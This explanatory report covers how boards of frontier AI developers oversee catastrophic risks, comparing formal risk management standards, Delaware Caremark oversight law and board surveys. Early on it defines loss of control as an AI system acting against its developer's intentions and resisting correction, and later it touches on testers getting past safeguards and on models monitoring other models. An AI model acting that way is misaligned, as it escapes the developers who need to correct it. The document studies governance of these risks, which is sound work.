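# How boards of AI developers oversee safety risks, compared with formal risk management systems

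## What a board does and what a formal risk management system does

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and answer for how the managers run the business. A formal risk management system is a set of written processes, roles and reports that the company's staff use to identify, assess, treat and monitor what could go wrong. A company can have a good system and still have directors who don't understand its worst dangers, and this gap matters most where the dangers are most severe.

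Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet. Three dangers from these models are especially severe: weapons uplift, cyberattack and loss of control. Weapons uplift is when a model helps someone make a biological, chemical or other weapon of mass harm that they could not otherwise have made. Cyberattack is when a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, either for a malicious user or on its own. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot readily correct or stop it. In all three cases, most victims would have no connection to the company.

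### Directors, committees and managers

In the United States, the legal starting point is usually the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which provides that a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. At almost every large company, managers run the business under the board's direction, and directors monitor what they do, question it and sometimes overrule it. Lipton, Cain and colleagues write in *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a guide from the law firm Wachtell Lipton, that boards cannot and should not take part in day-to-day risk management, though they should actively monitor the main risks. One reason is that directors who ran the safety tests themselves would have nobody independent to check them.

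Directors also have limited time. Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits directors, analysed the filings of 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. Their boards met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and the median board met six times. The average board had 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 were independent, meaning roughly that they neither worked for the company nor had other substantial ties to it. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive was the only director who was not independent. These figures show how much a typical director depends on what one executive and that executive's staff choose to present. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the sample, so the figures are a baseline for large companies rather than a description of AI developers.

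Boards divide their work among committees, which are smaller groups of directors. Each committee has a charter that sets out what it covers, who may sit on it and what it may do. Under the Delaware Code, a committee may consist of a single director and may exercise nearly all the board's powers, but it may not change the bylaws or approve matters on which shareholders must vote. The bylaws or the resolution that creates the committee determine how much of that power it has. Two companies can therefore each have a "safety committee" even though only one of those committees has the power to stop a product.

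The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025) reports that nearly half the companies in the Russell 3000, a broader American index, have three committees or fewer, typically for audit, pay and nominating directors. NC State's *Board Oversight of Risks*, which draws on a 2024 survey, reports that most boards delegate risk oversight to a committee, and that outside finance this is usually the audit committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to discuss the policies that govern how management assesses and handles risk. As Lipton and colleagues describe the rule, those discussions should also cover major financial exposures. An audit committee could meet this requirement without discussing how a product might affect the public.

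The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. But the Caremark duty requires directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings. The quality of their oversight therefore depends heavily on what the reports contain.

### The steps of a formal system

Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing bodies, published *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017). It describes enterprise risk management (ERM), a formal system that covers all of a company's risks together, through 20 principles in five groups: governance and culture, strategy, performance, review, and reporting. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 31000, sets out principles, a framework and a process for any kind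 of organisation. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and has since marked it for revision. Companies cannot be certified against ISO 31000, so a company that claims to follow it is describing its own practice, and the reliability of the claim depends on any audit behind it.

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that may help someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon.

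Staff first identify the risk by describing its source (the model's knowledge of biology), the event they fear (a novice gets past a step that would otherwise have stopped them) and the consequences. ISO advises organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the source, which matters here because the novice is outside the company. It also advises staff to consider their biases and the limits of their knowledge.

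Next they assess how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given the controls already in place. They might give novices a harmless stand-in task, with and without the model, and compare the results. They might ask biologists to probe the model's answers, or pay testers to trick it into answering questions it should refuse. None of this yields a firm probability of an attack. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and says that combining techniques generally gives more insight than using one.

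To interpret a risk assessment, a company has to compare it with a risk tolerance, the most risk it says it will accept. (COSO uses the term "risk appetite" and ISO "risk criteria", which differ in detail but also concern how much risk is acceptable.) A usable tolerance for the example would give a probability and a severity, such as (with invented figures) no more than one chance in 100,000 a year that the model contributes decisively to an attack that kills a thousand people. The company could check whether it had exceeded a limit in this form, which it could not do with a statement like "we take biological risk seriously". ISO advises setting the criteria at the start of the assessment and amending them later if necessary. This order matters because a company that picks its limit after seeing the test results can pick one that the model meets. NC State found that only about a quarter of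 organisations outside financial services had formally stated a risk appetite.

If the risk is too high, the company treats it. ISO lists seven options, and they look rather different when the product is an AI model:

- The developer can avoid the risk by not releasing the model, or by not training it.
- It can remove the source, for instance by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data.
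- It can lower the likelihood, with software that blocks dangerous answers or checks on who gets access.
- It can reduce the consequences, though a software company has little hold over vaccines or hospitals.
- It can share the risk through insurance or contracts, which spreads the financial loss and does nothing for the victims.
- It can knowingly retain the risk.
- It can take more risk in pursuit of an opportunity, such as reaching the market before a competitor.

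Staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and treat it further if it is not. ISO says that decision makers should know the nature and extent of that risk.

Monitoring comes next, because controls do not always work as their designers assume. A user may publish a way round the safeguards a week after release, or a new experiment may show that novices gain more from the model than the first tests suggested. In either case, staff should return to the assessment. They report all this to senior managers and the board. Although the steps are presented in sequence, ISO describes the process as iterative in practice.

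Companies usually ask what threatens a strategy they have already chosen. COSO argues that the most significant causes of lost value are a strategy that does not fit the company's mission and the implications of the strategy itself. For an AI developer, the strategy is to build ever more capable models, and the biological risk is one of its implications. A risk management system that starts only when a model is ready for testing is too late to inform the decision to build it.

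ISO's definition of risk is also a limitation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own, so harm to outsiders counts fully only if their safety is among those objectives. ISO partly addresses this by telling companies to consider their obligations, their voluntary commitments and the views of those affected, but each company decides how much weight to give them.

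### Who does the work: the three lines model

The three lines model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is the usual guide to who should carry out these steps. The IIA (2020) issued it as a revision of the older "three lines of defense" and updated the wording in 2024. The lines are roles rather than departments, and they operate at the same time.

Operating managers, who make the product and are responsible for its risks, form the first line. At an AI developer, they are the people who train and release models. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They supply expertise, and they monitor and challenge the operating managers. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks whether the company's governance and controls work, and reports to both the board and management.

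Internal audit differs from the risk staff in its independence from management. The IIA holds that risk and compliance staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. The head of internal audit reports primarily to the board, which hires and fires that person and can meet them without managers present. To protect their independence, auditors make no management decisions and decline to vouch for work they recently ran.

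In the biological example, the team that tests the model would normally be doing second-line work. Even if its members are scrupulous, they ultimately report to a chief executive who wants to release the model. Internal auditors could check whether the team ran every test that the written procedure requires and whether the right people signed the results. But few auditors could judge whether the tests were a good measure of what a novice could do without help from outside specialists in biology and machine learning.

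Internal audits can also leave many risks unexamined. In *Risk Oversight*, a note for directors, Gupta and Leech (2014) observed that these audits usually cover only a small percentage of an organisation's risks, each at a single point in time, and that boards often do not learn how rigorously each area was examined, if at all. They based this on professional experience rather than a count, and the note is more than a decade old, but it still gives boards a reason not to treat an internal audit review as conclusive.

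### Overseeing the system and reviewing a specific risk

ISO's list of what organisations often expect of their oversight bodies includes ensuring that the systems for managing risks are in place and operating effectively, and understanding the risks that the organisation faces. A board can do either of these without the other.

A board that oversees the system asks whether the company has a process and whether it works, while a board that reviews a specific risk examines one named danger, the evidence on it and the decision it calls for. For the model that may help a novice, the questions might differ as follows.

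| Matter | Overseeing the system | Reviewing the specific risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Do staff have a procedure for finding new dangers, and did they follow it for this model? | Which steps in making a weapon does the model make easier, compared with a search engine and a textbook? |
| Assessment | Did someone outside the product team run or check the tests? | How much better did novices do with the model, how sure are the testers, and who disagrees with them? |
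| Tolerance | Has the board approved a limit? | Would we accept this probability of this many deaths? |
| Treatment | Does every safeguard have an owner and a date for its next test? | How did testers get past the safeguards, and how long did it take them? |
| Decision | Did the authorised people approve the release? | Should the company release the model, restrict it or withhold it? |

NC State suggests asking whether each director can accurately describe the company's risk framework, which tests knowledge of the process, and whether each can correctly name the company's top risks, which tests knowledge of the risks themselves. But naming the top risks still falls well short of reviewing them, since a director can put "biological misuse" at the top of a list without having seen any test results.

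Oversight of the risk management system can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. Suppose the procedure requires a written biology test, and the model scores below the threshold. The staff ran the test, the auditors confirmed it and the managers signed. If the real obstacle for a novice is laboratory technique, and the model is good at coaching people through it from photographs, the danger remains even though every answer in the middle column of the table is satisfactory. AI developers' safety frameworks, their published policies for limiting catastrophic risks from models, can fail in the same way because they are also procedures.

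Summaries add to the problem. NC State reports that over 80% of public companies discuss an aggregate risk report at a designated board meeting. Gupta and Leech describe a common practice in which managers name the company's top risks once a year and the board sees a list of 10, 20 or 50, often on a "heat map" that colours each risk by its seriousness. If staff score seriousness by multiplying the chance of harm by the number of people harmed, a one-in-ten chance of harming 100 people and a one-in-100,000 chance of harming a million both score 10. The two risks get the same colour, though few directors would handle them alike. Gupta and Leech add that boards rarely hear about effective treatments that management decided against. In the example, the directors might see an amber square and the words "safeguards in place", and never learn that some staff had argued for withholding the model.

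Reviewing specific risks also has weaknesses. Directors can examine only the dangers that someone brings to them, and time spent on biological risks leaves less for cyberattacks. The evidence usually comes from the staff whose work is under review, and a director without the relevant scientific knowledge may mistake a fluent presentation for a strong result. The next model or change to the safeguards can invalidate a review's conclusion. Directors who enjoy the detail may also start doing management's job, choosing a safeguard's settings when they should be holding someone else accountable for them.

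Lipton and colleagues recommend that a board formally review the risk management system at least once a year, but say this review cannot replace dealing with specific major issues as they arise. When a board has six scheduled meetings a year, a decision to release a model may well fall between two of them, so managers must know that they can and should contact the directors without waiting for the next meeting.

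The two kinds of oversight support each other. Without a working risk management system, directors have no reliable evidence to review. Reviewing a specific risk also tests the system in a way that a report on procedures cannot. If directors trace the biological risk back to the raw results and find that the amber square rested on one written examination, they learn something about that model and have reason to doubt the other squares as well.

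## What the law requires of directors

The Caremark duty requires little of directors, both in setting up a reporting system and in responding to its warnings. It is named after a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a health care company. According to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, later courts have read that decision as allowing two claims against directors. One is that they failed to set up any system of reporting or controls. The other is that they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a "red flag" (warning sign) that it produced.

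Both claims require bad faith. Yim, Cohen and colleagues write in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that even gross negligence is not enough, because the directors must have consciously disregarded their responsibilities. Conscious disregard is hard to prove, but a director who loses may have to pay damages personally. Many Delaware companies have charters that exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out that these exemptions do not cover disloyalty, and the Delaware Supreme Court has classified oversight failures as disloyalty since 2006.

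The first claim roughly corresponds to overseeing the risk management system, and the second to reviewing a specific risk. A board can defeat the first claim by showing that it tried in good faith to set up a reasonable reporting system, even if the system has no stated risk tolerance and no independent checks. But the courts expect more rigorous oversight of "mission critical" risks, which are those central to the business, and directors need regular reports on each of these risks specifically. A company-wide risk programme might not be enough if it doesn't include such reports.

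The second claim depends on a warning reaching the directors. Directors who hear nothing about biological misuse have not ignored a warning about it, even if they made little effort to find out. Once warned, they must respond in good faith, but the law does not require them to respond well. A review thorough enough to uncover a badly designed biology test would go far beyond what the law requires.

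### Cases that courts allowed to proceed

Most Caremark rulings decide whether to dismiss a lawsuit at the start. The judge assumes that the shareholders' specific factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. If the judge refuses to dismiss, the case continues, but the court has not yet found that the directors did anything wrong.

Before suing directors, shareholders usually demand to inspect the company's books and records under Section 220 of the Delaware Code. Minutes and board papers therefore become the main evidence. If a subject never appears in them, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it.

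The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers. A listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. Managers had received ten listeria reports in the previous year. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder who brought the case alleged that none of these reports reached the board or appeared in its minutes for that year. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety.

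Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had sanitation manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this showed management had done something but the board had made no effort. Since the company made only ice cream, food safety was mission critical, and the lack of any board-level system for monitoring it supported an inference of bad faith. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2019) concluded that a board may breach its duty if it leaves compliance entirely to management. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), from another firm, Jones Day, stresses the ruling's limits, describing the facts as unusual and the legal standard as unchanged.

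The ruling on Clovis Oncology, also in 2019, concerned the second claim. Clovis had no drugs on the market and was relying heavily on an experimental lung cancer drug. The Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court) rejected the argument that the directors had no reporting system, because a board committee was responsible for compliance and the directors regularly received detailed information about the drug's trial. But the trial's rules counted only confirmed responses to the drug, and the shareholders alleged that the board's own papers showed managers were publishing a success rate that included unconfirmed ones. The judge inferred that the directors understood the difference and did nothing, and let the claim proceed. A similar claim might arise at an AI developer if a director who knew the testing rules could see from the board's papers that managers had left failed safety tests out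 of a published score.

Shareholders brought both claims against Boeing's board after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports, and the shareholders alleged that it failed to act on the warning from the first crash. Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk in general, and managers sometimes raised safety with the directors, but the Delaware Court of Chancery found neither enough to defeat the case in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* (2026), a law firm's guidance for directors, concludes that general risk oversight and ad hoc updates may not be enough for a mission-critical risk. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the court allowed the case against the directors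 to continue but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

The court applied similar reasoning in a 2025 case about Teligent, a drug company. The directors cited occasional communications from management about compliance with drug regulations. The judge replied that a board fails the basic requirement if it lets managers choose whether to report on central compliance risks, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. An AI developer's board would be in a similar position if it learned of a failed safeguard only when the chief executive chose to report it.

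None of these rulings held a director liable. Boeing's case ended in a settlement, under which the company received $237.5 million and agreed to reform its governance. Meta's directors settled an oversight case about users' data in July 2025, one day into the trial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025).

The full trial in the Blue Bell case ended in March 2026. The former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that monthly board meetings produced detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). With judgment still to come, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a victory for the directors as highly probable, although some testimony about the reporting system had surprised the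 court.

### Business risk and breach of law

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers had installed. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the discovery. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, although it accepted that the company had suffered a serious trauma and that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one of them had received a briefing. The reporting may have been poor, but the judge did not consider it bad faith. The shareholders also had not identified a law that SolarWinds broke by having weak defences.

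The last point matters because Delaware courts treat business risk differently from breach of law. Companies make money by taking risks, and some reasonable risks turn out badly. If judges could impose personal liability in hindsight, directors might refuse ventures that their shareholders would want. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, explain that directors may use their judgment about business risks but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. This distinction makes sense as a rule between directors and shareholders, but it makes less sense to the victims of a dangerous product, whose injuries are the same whether or not a statute covered the product.

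A second Boeing case shows how far the courts will defer to a board that has a working system. The 2021 settlement required Boeing to create an Aerospace Safety Committee and to have at least three directors with relevant knowledge or experience. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back or recorded their removal. In an audit after the accident, a regulator alleged 97 instances of noncompliance.

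Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the shareholders' case. She was also the judge who had allowed the first Boeing case to proceed. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers about inexperienced workers, defective parts and work done out of sequence. Zurn regarded these reports as evidence that the board was paying attention. Yim and colleagues set out what she required of a red flag:

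- It must show so clear a need to act that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
- The directors must actually have seen it.
- It must point to misconduct similar to whatever caused the eventual harm.
- It must concern more than a routine business risk.

By this standard, even reports of years of noncompliance did not count. The board knew that workers were failing to "stamp" completed manufacturing steps correctly, but managers were telling it how they planned to fix the problem. The shareholders also could not rely on Boeing's production targets. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the shareholders had not alleged that the targets broke any law, and that keeping the targets despite known general safety risks did not establish bad faith.

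The court had to decide only whether the directors had consciously disregarded the manufacturing problems, not whether they had examined them well enough. A board can therefore meet its legal duty with regular reports and an expert committee, even if the danger described in those reports persists.

Courts are less forgiving when directors knowingly let a company keep breaking the law. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the board responded to warnings about illegal practices but took a year and a half to end them while the company worked out how to replace the revenue. Yim and colleagues report that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found this delay enough to support an inference of bad faith. She also accepted that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag, and that several weaker warnings could add up to one.

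### An AI developer's directors

Weapons uplift, cyberattack and loss of control would very probably be mission-critical risks for a company whose main business is frontier models. It is less clear whether a court would treat them as business risks or legal compliance matters, since a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

A developer that voluntarily adopts a safety framework and then departs from it has broken its own policy, but not necessarily the law. California's SB 53, however, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories to the EU Code of Practice can use it to show that they meet binding duties under European law. If a developer covered by SB 53 skips a test that its framework requires, it may now be acting illegally, and directors who knowingly allow this would face much greater legal risk than they did before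 the statute.

The statute mostly turns *following the framework* into a legal obligation, however. If the framework sets a weak test, the company can run the test, publish what it must and release the model lawfully. For the model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, the current cases suggest roughly these results:

- If the directors never arranged to receive the results of dangerous-capability tests, they would resemble Blue Bell's board, and the first Caremark claim might succeed in getting past dismissal.
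- If managers told them that staff had skipped a legally required test, and they approved the release anyway to beat a competitor, they would be closer to the Regions Bank board. This would be the strongest case against them.
- If staff ran every required test but disagreed about the results, and the directors heard both sides and approved the release, the law would probably protect them even if the model later contributed to an attack.

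The third decision could matter most to the public, and it is the one that judges are least willing to second-guess.

Shareholders might still argue that AI risk is too extreme to treat as ordinary business risk. In the SolarWinds case, the judge left open an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors could be liable for failing to oversee a business risk. Harvard's Safra Center thinks some AI applications could plausibly fit that hypothetical. It also reads the decision as giving some weight to non-binding industry rules, which might include safety frameworks.

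Meson goes further and calls the AI risk management framework from NIST, an American standards agency, voluntary in name but mandatory in effect. This seems too strong, at least for directors. He acknowledges that there is not yet a body of court decisions citing the framework by name. Much of his argument also concerns negligence, which courts judge by what a reasonable company would have done, while a Caremark claim requires bad faith.

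### Who could sue

A Caremark claim belongs to the company, which receives any damages. Shareholders can bring the claim on the company's behalf only if they first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, typically because too many directors face a real threat of liability. If a model contributed to an attack, the victims and their families could not use Caremark to sue the directors, although they might have other claims against the company.

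At a private AI developer, the possible plaintiffs are mostly founders, employees with shares and large investors. Few would want to accuse the board in public while the company was growing quickly. They might change their minds after a disaster, and a bankruptcy could put someone else in charge of the claim. In the Teligent case, the plaintiff acted through an administrator appointed after the company's bankruptcy, as Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains.

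Executives can also be sued over failures of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera takes this to mean that senior officers must pass credible warnings upward instead of suppressing them. An AI developer's head of safety could therefore have a personal legal reason to make sure the board hears about a failed test.

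All of this applies only to Delaware companies. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Washington law governs its directors' duties.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. If they give up revenue to protect outsiders, they can cite the outsiders' safety as a reason in itself, whereas directors of an ordinary company would usually justify the decision by its long-term value to shareholders.

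Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to withhold a dangerous model than directors of a conventional corporation, but the law does little to compel them to do so. The Delaware Code does not specify how much weight each interest should receive, and a director meets the balancing duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. If the board decided that a model's benefits to medicine and to investors outweighed a one-in-10,000 chance of mass casualties, a court would be unlikely to overturn that decision, although many members of the public might object to it.

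The people who might suffer the harm cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under the Code, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can enforce it, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that amount is smaller. At a private company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion of shares. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, failing to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the charter's exemption from damages.

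An ordinary Caremark claim has no 2% threshold, so a shareholder with a smaller stake could bring one. That shareholder might argue that a charter committing the company to safe AI makes safety mission critical almost by definition. That argument would help show that the board needed a safety reporting system, but the shareholder would still have to prove bad faith.

### Whether the duty is changing

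Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI risk (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, which indexes legal commentary into autumn 2026, lists no such decision either, though it could easily miss one.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera expects existing doctrine to remain adequate, arguing that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard. He focuses on companies that use AI to monitor their own compliance. If the software misses a problem, the directors receive no warning and so have not ignored one. But they may need to act on signs that the monitoring itself has failed, such as a fall in the number of alerts while whistleblower complaints continue. The same reasoning would apply to a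 developer that uses one model to watch another for signs of loss of control.

Commentators disagree about how demanding the doctrine has become. Recent rulings have extended it to officers. They have also extended it to failures to respond to sexual misconduct at work, as Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes. Yim and colleagues think the second Boeing decision moves back towards a narrower view. Shiman's *Oversizing Caremark* (2025) examined every Delaware Caremark case since the doctrine began and found that courts rarely impose liability. By "oversizing", Shiman means that Caremark's reputation has outgrown its legal effect, not that judges have stretched the duty too far.

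Shiman's finding fits the cases better than the idea that directors of AI developers face a serious threat of liability. He also finds that the perception of a stricter duty has changed how boards behave, and law firms' advice encourages this. Wachtell Lipton (2026) tells companies that liability is rare where board committees receive reports on mission-critical risks, respond appropriately and document what they did. Directors of AI developers have good reason to follow that advice, but the easiest parts to prove in court are that the committee met and kept minutes.

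## Do boards with formal risk systems also examine specific risks?

Researchers have two main explanations for why companies adopt formal risk management systems, and each predicts different behavior from directors afterwards. If directors want the system because they need to know what risks managers are taking, they should examine specific risks more closely once they have it. If the company mainly wants to convince regulators, investors and rating agencies that it is well run, directors will probably carry on as before, a pattern researchers call symbolic adoption.

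More worryingly, a formal system may replace the board's examination of specific risks. Suppose an AI developer's directors used to spend an hour every few months questioning the head of biological testing. After the company sets up a formal system, they receive a heat map instead. They may feel better informed, but they no longer hear about the experiments.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, was pessimistic about enterprise risk management (ERM) in his well-known paper *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009). He argued that accounting and auditing had shaped ERM, so it favoured activities that leave records for auditors to check. He also objected to treating an organisation's appetite for risk as a single quantity, when in practice it emerges from arguments between people. He thought ERM was poorly suited to dangers that spread between organisations,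 as they had among banks in the financial crisis.

The usual reply comes from agency theory. Managers know more than shareholders and may want different things, so directors monitor managers on the shareholders' behalf, and enterprise risk management (ERM) gives directors information for doing so. Beasley, Branson and Pagach (2015) tested this in *An analysis of the maturity and strategic impact of investments in ERM*. If boards use ERM to monitor managers, boards of companies with mature systems should carry out specific activities, such as receiving reports on the top risks. If adoption is symbolic, those activities should mostly be missing.

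This is a reasonable test of whether a system exists only on paper, but it does not fully address Power's concern. He was worried about companies that run the process and document it thoroughly. A board could receive every report on the list and still learn mainly about the process.

### What directors say about their own boards

*The State of Risk Oversight* (2024) found that boards discuss an aggregate risk report at over 80% of public companies. NC State ran the survey with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It included 99 public companies, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower. The figure also doesn't show how long directors spent on any one risk.

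Fewer companies have written down their risk appetite. EY Center for Board Matters' *Remaking risk oversight* (2026) reports a survey of 157 public company directors by the publisher Corporate Board Member and the accounting and consulting firm EY. Of these directors, 43% said their company had formally stated and documented its risk appetite. Excluding financial companies, which face stricter rules, the figure was 30%. Yet 58% said their board continuously reassessed the company's risk appetite, so at least 15% of the directors reported continuous reassessment without saying that their company had a formally documented risk appetite.

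Some directors EY interviewed thought the document mattered less than the conversations needed to write it. Power might have agreed, since he saw risk appetite as the product of such arguments. But conversation alone does not give directors a limit to check a model against.

In the same survey, some 42% of directors said that losing a critical supplier would disrupt their company significantly or severely, but only 27% regularly received reports on their company's dependence on key suppliers. By contrast, 75% received reports on incidents such as breaches and outages. Boards were therefore more likely to hear about past failures than about the dependence that could cause the next one, and for a catastrophic risk, a report of the first incident may come too late to be much use.

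EY's interviews also include an example of a formal system leading to a specific decision. A risk executive said that one board formally involved the chief risk officer in strategy discussions, and that one of these discussions delayed a product launch until the company was better able to handle the risks. Agency theory predicts this, but the example is a single account from someone in the profession. Another executive said managers tend not to raise a problem until they have a solution, which would leave directors little to examine while they could still influence the outcome.

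The EY Center for Board Matters asked directors to rate their company's risk function, including internal audit. While 46% gave it the highest rating for maintaining controls and compliance, only 25% did so for identifying emerging risks and 24% for informing strategic decisions. These answers fit Power's complaint fairly well, but they are directors' opinions, and EY sells advice on improving risk management.

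Boards seem to discuss AI more often than they adopt formal policies on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) cites a survey of public company directors by Diligent, which sells software to boards. Only 22% said their board had adopted formal policies on AI governance or oversight. Another 60% had discussed the subject or planned to, a figure that doesn't separate the two groups. The article gives no sample size and is mainly about companies that use AI rather than those that build frontier models. Still, the result suggests that boards can discuss AI before they have a formal system as well as after.

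Quantifying risks is rarer still. *Governance Surveys*, from NACD, an association of American directors, cites a 2025 survey by the insurance broker Aon in which only 14% of companies quantified their exposure to their top risks. Without such an estimate, a board can discuss a risk at length but can't check whether it exceeds a numerical limit.

### The closest comparison

The 2015 study by Beasley and colleagues comes closest to testing whether boards with formal risk systems also discuss particular risks. It uses 645 survey responses from 2011 and 2012. About half came from chief financial officers, and only 145 of the organisations were public companies. The researchers scored each ERM system's maturity from 3 to 14 by adding three answers about how complete, systematic and developed it was. They also asked whether the full board reviewed and discussed the top risks in a specific meeting,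 and 53% of respondents said it did.

Such a meeting is not the same as a specific-risk review, because directors may spend it going down a list. But it is closer than receiving a report. The paper's published averages and correlations imply roughly the following shares of boards that held one:

| Part of the formal system | Where the organisation had it | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Formal report on top risks, at least annually, to the board or a committee | 78% | 32% |
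| Written policy on enterprise-wide risk management | 79% | 45% |
| Chief risk officer or equivalent | 73% | 44% |

The first column has much higher numbers, which suggests that formal systems do not usually replace discussion. However, around a fifth of full boards did not discuss the top risks in a specific meeting even where the board or a committee received a formal report. The comparison also does not adjust for company size or stock market listing, and large public companies were more likely to have both the formal system and the meeting.

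Beasley and colleagues allowed for such differences in a regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other measured factors constant. With 19 other factors held constant, the maturity of the system had no statistically significant link with whether the full board met to discuss the top risks. The coefficient was 0.115, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.31. Maturity was strongly linked with whether directors received a formal report on those risks, with a coefficient of 0.854 and an interval from about 0.63 to 1.08.

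This is weaker evidence for symbolic adoption than it seems, for two reasons. One is that the link with reports is partly built into the maturity score. The top answer to one of the three questions behind the score described a process "with regular reporting of top risk exposures to the board", so a company that sent its board regular reports would tend to score higher by definition.

The other reason is that the regression controls for the report. If formal systems encourage discussion *by producing reports*, comparing only boards that are alike in receiving a report removes much of the effect that agency theory predicts. The weak result for the meeting might then mean only that the meeting adds little beyond the report.

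The paper also analysed the 218 financial companies separately. Two of the five measures of board activity had at least a weakly significant link with maturity in this group, compared with all five among the other 427 organisations. The paper suggests that heavy regulation may lead some financial companies to adopt ERM "in name only". That is plausible, and would be a concern for AI developers as more of their safety procedures become legal requirements. But a smaller sample also makes it harder to reach statistical significance. For instance, guidance to managers on assessing risks had a larger coefficient among financial companies than among the others, but it was not statistically significant.

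Beasley and colleagues concluded that their results fit agency theory better than symbolic adoption. The results make it unlikely that most mature systems exist only on paper, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the directors examined anything beyond the list of top risks.

### Board involvement and the maturity of the system

*The Influence of Board of Directors' Risk Oversight on Risk Management Maturity* (Ittner and Keusch, 2015) covers a more relevant group, 297 publicly traded firms headquartered in 28 countries. Ittner and Keusch knew which companies had answered the survey, so they could combine the answers with accounts, share prices and information about directors.

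The study measured board involvement by how actively the board helped assess, monitor and communicate the company's main risks and its strategies for managing them. Risk management maturity covered practices for identifying and measuring risks, communicating about them, holding people accountable and maintaining a culture that takes risk seriously, as Keusch explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Why the Whole Board Needs to be on Top of Risk Management*. A high involvement score could come from examining specific risks, overseeing the risk management system or both, so the study cannot separate the two.

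Boards were least involved where the company had not formally assigned them responsibility for risk oversight. They were more involved where committee charters assigned it, more still where the full board held it, and most involved where both the full board and at least one committee did. Having a dedicated risk committee made no detectable difference. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Ittner suggested that some companies may set up such committees for show.

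Companies with more involved boards also had more mature risk management. Among companies that had formally assigned responsibility to the board, a committee or both, the choice among these was linked to maturity only through how involved the board was.

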